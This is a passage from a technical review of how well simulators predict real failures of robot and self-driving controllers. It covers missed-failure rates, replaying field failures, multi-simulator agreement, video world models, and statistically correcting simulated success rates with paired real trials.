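Real trials of simulated failures measure only $h$, the share that also fail in reality, so they can't establish how many real failures the simulator misses. In the pedestrian test, the simulated failure rate $s$ was about 0.02 and $h$ was 5/8. With those values, the simulator would miss 7 percent of real failures if one simulated success in 1,000 failed in reality, and 84 percent if one in 15 did, as happened on the track. The 84 percent figure is probably much too high, because ten of the 15 track runs used settings close to unsafe ones. None of the five runs with clearly safe settings failed, but five successes rule out only failure rates above 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

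Showing that $m$ is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 track runs without a failure, by the $3/n$ rule. About eight people needed half a day for around 25 runs, so 3,000 runs would take them about 120 half-days, not counting the setup.

One hardware trial is often not enough to show that a simulated failure is a false alarm. Two of the four runs of the first predicted failure on the track were safe, so a team that ran it only once could easily have dismissed it. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human--Robot Teams* (2016), an early study of a robot that hands objects to people, describes a harder case. In one simulated test, the control program crashed because its motion planner took too long and the code had no way to handle the delay. The crash might never happen on the real robot, where the computing load is different, but more trials could not completely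 rule it out. The study suggests assuming that the crash happens as often on the real robot as in simulation.

The same study compared the simulation with experiments on the real robot and found errors in both directions. In an early version of the simulation, the robot's grip failed in 20 percent of handovers, compared with 3 percent in the experiments. But the simulated sensors did not reproduce other failures that the experimenters had seen.

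To measure missed failures, researchers have to choose their real tests regardless of whether the controller passed in simulation, as Stocco and colleagues did. The robot arm trials in *SO-101 Bench* also compared paired runs. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues call for benchmarks that publish all four combinations of passes and failures in simulation and reality, and that separate routine situations from those close to the limit. The separation matters because even a poor simulator's results will mostly match real ones when the tests are easy.

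### Replaying real failures in the simulator

When real failures are rare, paired tests find few of them. A team that already has robots in use can instead start from failures that have happened:

1. Collect failures and ordinary successes from real runs of one version of the controller.
2. Rebuild the conditions of each run in the simulator from its logs, without using the same runs to tune the simulator.
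3. Run each reconstruction several times and count how many of the real failures recur.
4. For those that recur, check whether the conditions lie within the ranges that the search may try, and whether the search finds the failure without help.

If a real failure does not recur when reconstructed in simulation, the simulator cannot produce it, provided the reconstruction is accurate. If it recurs only under conditions the search is not allowed to try, the search could not have found it. If the search was allowed to try those conditions and still missed the failure, the algorithm needs more runs or a better scoring function. Ordinary successes serve as a control, because a simulator in which every robot falls would reproduce every real fall.

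Several studies have done parts of this. Dao and Fern tried to reproduce one known failure, Digit's backward falls, and could not. Fremont and colleagues used the timings from four track runs, including the one with the collision, to simulate each run five times. The real and simulated paths differed by about 5 to 11 meters or seconds at the worst point, while repeated simulations of the same run differed from one another by about 1 to 4. They did not report whether the simulated car hit the pedestrian again.

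Surrealist, the search tool that the professional robot testers tried, was originally built for drones. It rebuilds real flights by adjusting simulated obstacles, and then creates harder versions of them, according to *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025). It therefore searches for new failures rather than counting missed ones. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* reports that Surrealist's developers used only the generator when they adapted the tool to ANYmal, and left rebuilding real runs to future work.

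Chambers and colleagues compared the faults found by their search, SaFUZZ, with those that developers had found by other means. They froze a copy of the drone software in January 2024 and let normal development continue for 18 months, with thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights. They then ran SaFUZZ on the frozen copy and went through the developers' changes and fault reports. The developers had found only one mode-switching fault that was already in the frozen copy. SaFUZZ found that fault and six others that the developers had missed. This is good evidence that the search adds to ordinary testing, but one fault is far too few to estimate how many SaFUZZ misses, and the comparison covers only mode switching. During the field trials, the researchers also noticed that the real drone often registered a geofence breach earlier than expected.

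Replay also depends on what the robot records. A walking robot's log may contain joint angles and motor commands but not the friction under each foot. As with Digit, a change that makes the simulated robot fall may not be what made the real one fall. Measuring the floor's friction separately avoids this problem, but someone has to measure it before the floor dries.

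## Other simulators, learned world models and field data

Replaying real failures can show that a simulator lacks something, but only after those failures have happened. A team can also repeat the search in a second simulator, run the policy inside generated video, or search around ordinary recorded runs. Each option replaces some of the training simulator's assumptions and keeps others.

### Accepting only failures that two simulators share

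In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) present MultiSim, which looks for roads on which a lane-keeping system leaves its lane in two simulators at once. They used three driving simulators: BeamNG, in which car bodies can deform, and Udacity and Donkey, in which they are rigid. They tested three neural networks that steer from camera images: DAVE-2, ViT and TCP.

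MultiSim uses a genetic algorithm to generate roads, each described by the lengths and angles of its segments. The algorithm combines and alters promising roads, then tests the car on each new one in two simulators. It favors roads that differ from earlier ones and make the car stray far from the lane's center, by similar distances in both simulators. MultiSim counts a road as a failure only if the car strays more than 2.2 meters in both.

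Sorokin and colleagues then drove a sample of the accepted roads five times each in the third simulator, and called a failure valid if the car failed every time. On average, 70 percent of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65 percent for an older method that searches two simulators separately and then exchanges the tests, and 47 percent for searches in a single simulator. But the last comparison favors MultiSim, because failures from a single simulator had to recur in both of the others.

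The best pair of simulators depended on the network. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99 percent of DAVE-2's failures and 98 percent of ViT's were valid, but only about 26 percent of TCP's were. For TCP, BeamNG and Udacity did best, with 80 percent. A higher percentage of valid failures didn't always mean a higher number of them. For DAVE-2, a search in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best pair did, along with more invalid ones.

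The table shows how much of the time budget each search used, on average, before finding its first valid failure. The budget was six hours, or three and a half for TCP. The ranges cover the different simulators and pairs.

| System under test | Two simulators | One simulator |
|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 35–56% | 22–26% |
| ViT | 34–60% | 37–51% |
| TCP | 31–41% | 59–80% |

Results varied so much between runs that few of these differences are statistically clear. To save time, Sorokin and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the roads on which BeamNG and Donkey would disagree, and skipped those roads. The number of valid failures per search rose from 4.1 to 8.3 for TCP but barely changed for the other two networks. In the example they examined, the skipped roads lay between those where the car failed and those where it coped, so skipping them removes the tests closest to the controller's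 limits.

No physical car drove these roads, so "valid" here means only that the simulators agreed. The networks' training data came from all three simulators, so the third was not new to them.

### Real failures that the agreement rule discards

In the earlier friction example, the real robot slips on floors with a friction coefficient below 0.35, but the simulated one slips only below 0.20 because the simulator leaves out a motor delay. Suppose a second simulator includes part of the delay, and its robot slips below 0.30. If the team requires both simulators to agree, it accepts only failures below 0.20, as before. If it accepts failures from either one, it also finds those between 0.20 and 0.30, but neither rule finds the failures between 0.30 and 0.35.

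Agreement between simulators is more useful against false alarms. Suppose a search returns 60 real failures and 40 false alarms, and a second simulator reproduces 80 percent of the real failures and 25 percent of the false alarms. If the team keeps only the reproduced cases, it has 48 real failures and 10 false alarms. The share of real failures rises from 60 to 83 percent, but the team loses 12 real failures. If half of the false alarms come from an error that both simulators share, all 20 of those recur, along with 5 of the others, and the share of real failures rises only to 66 percent.

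A team can avoid losing the failures that only one simulator shows by keeping them in a separate list. Each one points to a difference between the simulators, and a measurement on the robot might show which simulator is more accurate.

### Second simulators for humanoid robots

Developers of humanoid policies mostly use a second simulator as a check before hardware. Zhao and colleagues' AGILE workflow moves policies from Isaac Lab to MuJoCo. It exports a file with each policy that lists the joint names, observation order, history length and action scaling. The MuJoCo test and the robot's software both read this file, so a wrong entry can cause a fall in simulation before it damages the robot. The team also runs the same scripted scenarios with the same measurements in both simulators, which makes differences easier to interpret.

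*Booster Lab* describes a longer sequence for the Booster T1 humanoid. Its developers measure how the motors' torque falls with speed and put the resulting limits into the simulation, for example 60 newton-meters at the knee. The last replay before hardware runs in Webots and uses the real machine's robot model and interface. After failures in MuJoCo, in Webots or on the robot, the developers may change the training motions, randomization ranges or simulation settings and retrain.

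This feedback gradually makes the second simulator less independent. A team that keeps adjusting its training until the policy passes in MuJoCo is selecting policies that do well in MuJoCo, so the simulation optimization bias described by Muratore and colleagues applies there too.

Isaac Lab, MuJoCo and Webots compute contact forces differently, but standard robot models in all three normally treat the links as rigid and describe a foot's grip with a few contact points and a friction coefficient. If the real sole deforms and peels away from the floor at one edge, agreement between the three simulators is no evidence that they predict the resulting slip correctly. An error in the measured motor limits would also carry over to every simulator that uses them.

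A second simulator therefore mainly helps with failures the first can already produce, by showing which ones depend on a single engine. It can reveal other failures only if it models the mechanism the first one lacks and the team takes seriously failures that appear only in the second.

### Running a policy inside generated video

When a policy is tested in a video world model, the policy chooses actions based on camera images that the model predicts, and the model uses those actions to predict the next images. This repeats until the task ends. Nobody has to build object meshes or set friction coefficients, because the model has learned from recordings how scenes usually change.

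In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) fine-tuned the company's Veo 2 video generator on robot recordings. The model generates matching images for four cameras. The team used it to test eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each run lasted eight seconds, and people judged the videos. Across these and later experiments, the team compared the model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials.

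The model ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. The researchers then used an image generator to add unfamiliar objects, toys or colored cloths to the scenes, and built similar scenes in reality. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that extra toys would do the least harm, a new background more, and an unfamiliar target object the most. The videos also showed a possible cause, with the robot moving towards a banana when told to pick up an unfamiliar pink brush.

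The researchers also searched for unsafe behavior. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, selected generated scenes that contained a hazard that neither the picture nor the instruction revealed on its own. In one, the simulated robot hurried to grab a block and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The real robot did the same when the researchers recreated these scenes with props. The method can therefore find real failures, but these examples don't show how many of its predictions are false alarms.

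### What a high correlation can hide

Several teams report similar agreement between predicted and real success rates. *PlayWorld* (2026) describes a model trained on a robot's unsupervised play, *Physical Canvas* (2026) one that uses touch as well as images, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) one called HF-WM. The table uses Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when the predicted rates, plotted against the real ones, fall exactly on a rising straight line.

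| Study | Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | One policy under different changes to the scene | 0.86 |
| *PlayWorld* | Various policies, 20 real and 50 predicted runs each | 0.88 |
| *Physical Canvas* | Three policies on four tasks, average over tasks | 0.89 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Six policies, 90 runs each | 0.98 |

A high correlation doesn't mean the predicted rates are right. If three policies really succeed 40, 60 and 80 percent of the time and a model predicts 20, 30 and 40 percent, the correlation is 1. The direction of the error also varies. Choromanski and colleagues' model predicted success rates that were too low, while both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than in reality.

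The highest figure in the table comes from an easier test. HF-WM received the first image and the policy's full sequence of actions from each run, so the policy didn't respond to the generated images. Those actions can contain clues to the outcome, such as a second attempt to grasp something. A search for new failures has no recorded run to start from, so the policy has to react to the model's predictions.

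Correlations also depend on which policies the researchers compare. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a model tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits an error. Singh's audit of ANYmal D's learned simulator found an extreme case of this.

*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concluded that a learned world model's reliability depends more on following the robot's actions consistently over a long run than on the realism of individual frames. The study analyzed 324,000 short generated video segments, which form complete runs of about 20 to 30 segments each. People graded whether each complete run had the same outcome as the corresponding real one.

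### Failed grasps that look like successes

Robot recordings contain far more successes than failures, so a world model may learn that objects rise after a gripper closes. *MiraBench* (2026) gives an example in which the instruction describes a robot failing to lift a milk carton, but the generated video shows a clean lift.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured this bias. They altered the robot's actions in recordings of successful runs, for example by loosening its grip or making it let go too early. They then carried out the altered actions, in simulation or on a real arm, to see which failed. One model they tested predicts a success score as well as images. Even after further training on the official data, it predicted success for 80 percent of 484 failures from a set of simulated tabletop tasks. It also predicted failure for 31 percent of the successful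 runs, so its scores were no better than chance at distinguishing successes from failures.

They then continued the training with altered actions and their true outcomes. The best of the four retrained models wrongly predicted success for 30 percent of the failures, and the others did so for up to 43 percent. But the best one also wrongly predicted failure for 38 percent of successful runs, up from 31 percent before retraining. If 10 of 1,000 runs failed, the original model would flag 2 of the failures and about 307 successes, and the retrained one would flag 7 failures and about 376 successes. A search would still have to confirm each predicted failure by other means.

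Xu and colleagues compared generated images with photographs of what happened when a real robot arm moved a cup. After training on successes alone, the model's predictions looked more like success for 27 of 30 failing actions. Adding altered actions to the training data reduced this to 10 for one model and 12 for another. But people had chosen which kinds of error to include. When the researchers left out one kind, the improvement carried over to it unevenly, so this training may not help with a failure that nobody has listed.

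Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, tried a different correction. They had people mark physical errors in generated videos, such as an object that rises after the gripper has missed it, and trained a second network to detect them. They then trained the world model to avoid such errors. On 160 altered action sequences, the share of videos with an implausible interaction fell from 48 to 6 percent. Nobody carried out the actions on a robot, so this result doesn't show whether the videos were accurate, and a video of a successful grasp can look natural even if the real gripper would have dropped the object.

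A search depends most on whether a model predicts when a small change turns success into failure. *WorldFailBench* tests this with pairs of similar scenes in which a policy succeeds much less often in one than in the other. In one example, moving a basket made a policy fail in the reference simulator, but the world model still predicted success. On two-armed tasks, 95.2 percent of the responses from seven models understated the change in success rate. The models' predictions of how often policies failed because of poor planning or poor execution were also off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average.

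Video world models can reveal some failures that the original simulator cannot produce, especially those caused by unfamiliar objects or backgrounds. They are weakest on slips, missed grasps and other contact failures, and on cases where small changes decide the outcome. They can also produce false alarms. In one of Choromanski and colleagues' videos, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

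Some driving simulators combine generated images with programmed traffic and physics. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* describes OmniDreams, which generates camera images inside the AlpaSim simulator while AlpaSim's own programs control the traffic and physics. A generated image therefore can't remove a collision from the simulation, but it may mislead the policy, and any error in the physics remains.

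### Rebuilding recorded drives and near misses

Field data can supply starting points for a search. *BranchDrive* (2026) describes ScenarioNet, which converts driving logs into simulated scenes that a policy can drive through. AlpaSim and HUGSIM, two simulators used in *Lao Siji* (2026), render a three-dimensional reconstruction of a recorded scene from wherever the policy takes the car.

Testers can then add a danger that the recording didn't contain. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in Photorealistic Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) describes the NeuroNCAP simulator as offering 20 scenes in which another vehicle stops in the car's path or approaches from the front or side. *LaWanle* (2026) reports that in similar tests in reconstructed scenes, the driving systems UniAD and VAD collided in 89 and 93 percent of runs, respectively. People staged these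 dangers, so the figures measure how badly the systems handled known hazards and don't estimate how often they would crash on the road.

Replayed traffic produces false alarms of its own. If the simulated car brakes earlier than the recorded one did, a replayed car behind it keeps its recorded speed and hits it. *CausalDrive* (2026) calls these "ghost" collisions and reports that they become much rarer when a learned model lets the other cars respond. But a model that makes other drivers too cooperative could hide real collisions.

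For robots, engineers can look for near misses by applying the specification's robustness formula to real logs. Suppose a warehouse robot carrying six kilograms stumbles on a floor with a measured friction coefficient of 0.32 but recovers. The team rebuilds the run in simulation and runs a search that varies the friction from 0.25 to 0.40, the load from four to eight kilograms, and the timing of the stumble by a few tenths of a second. This keeps the search close to conditions that occurred, and may show that one more kilogram would have caused a fall.

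A rebuilt near miss can also reveal a gap in the search ranges or the simulator, as a replayed failure can. So field data can help engineers find all three kinds of unanticipated failure, but the first sign of a failure outside the simulator has to come from the real robot.

Recorded data can also supply a disturbance model. Silva, Caldas and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Testing Approach Based on Field Data*, did this for a patient-monitoring network of body sensors, which is not a learned controller. They used hospital records to calculate how often each vital sign moves from one risk level to another, and generated new test patients from these probabilities. If heart rate went from low to high risk in 3 of 1,000 recorded steps, a simulated patient's heart rate would have a 0.3 percent chance of doing so at each step.

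The same method could generate pushes and sensor errors for a robot, but it has two weaknesses for finding unanticipated failures. With simple counting, a change that never occurs in the records gets a probability of zero. Silva and colleagues also built a separate model for each vital sign, which doesn't capture how the signs change together. For a robot, separate models of floor friction and sensor delay would miss that cold weather might affect both at once.

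### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Real trials can also correct a simulator's overall success rate. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a policy under the same conditions in simulation and in reality, and use the average difference to adjust the results of many further simulations. In its simplest version, the estimate is

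$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - f_i\right).$$

The first term averages the results $f_j$ of $N$ simulated runs. The second is the correction from $n$ paired runs, where $Y_i$ is the real result and $f_i$ is the simulated one. Each result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Suppose a robot arm makes 60 paired runs.

| | Succeeded in reality | Failed in reality |
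|---|---|---|
| **Succeeded in simulation** | 45 | 9 |
| **Failed in simulation** | 0 | 6 |

In the paired runs, the arm succeeds 90 percent of the time in simulation and 75 percent in reality, so the correction is −15 percentage points. If it succeeds in 86 percent of 1,000 further simulations, the estimate is $86 - 15 = 71$ percent. This is lower than the 75 percent from the real runs alone because the 60 paired conditions happened to be slightly easier than average, at least in simulation.

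The combined estimate has a standard error of about 4.7 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for the real runs alone. Without a simulator, the team would need about 84 real runs for the same precision. But suppose 15 simulated successes had failed in reality and all six simulated failures had succeeded. The correction would still be −15 points, but the standard error would rise to about 7.5, so the team would get a more precise estimate from the real runs alone.

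Badithela and colleagues use a more cautious calculation that gives valid confidence intervals even for small samples. They tested it on a real arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. For a policy trained only to pick up a tomato, simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25 percent. For another policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20 percent. When they left out that policy's hardest starting position, the correlation dropped to about zero and the simulations no longer helped.

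More simulations help only up to a point, because they don't make the correction more precise. With 60 pairs, the main version of the method stopped improving within 5,000 simulated runs. The guarantee also requires that the real and simulated conditions come from the same distribution. Badithela and colleagues took their additional simulated objects from a separate collection, so they had to assume those objects were similar enough to the real ones.

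The team has to choose the paired conditions at random. If a search picked them because the simulated arm failed there, the correction would describe only those unusual conditions. Random pairs can also reveal individual failures that the simulator missed, such as the nine runs in the table that succeeded only in simulation. But they rarely catch uncommon ones. If a mechanism missing from the simulator causes one failure in 1,000 real runs, 60 pairs have a 94 percent chance of containing none.
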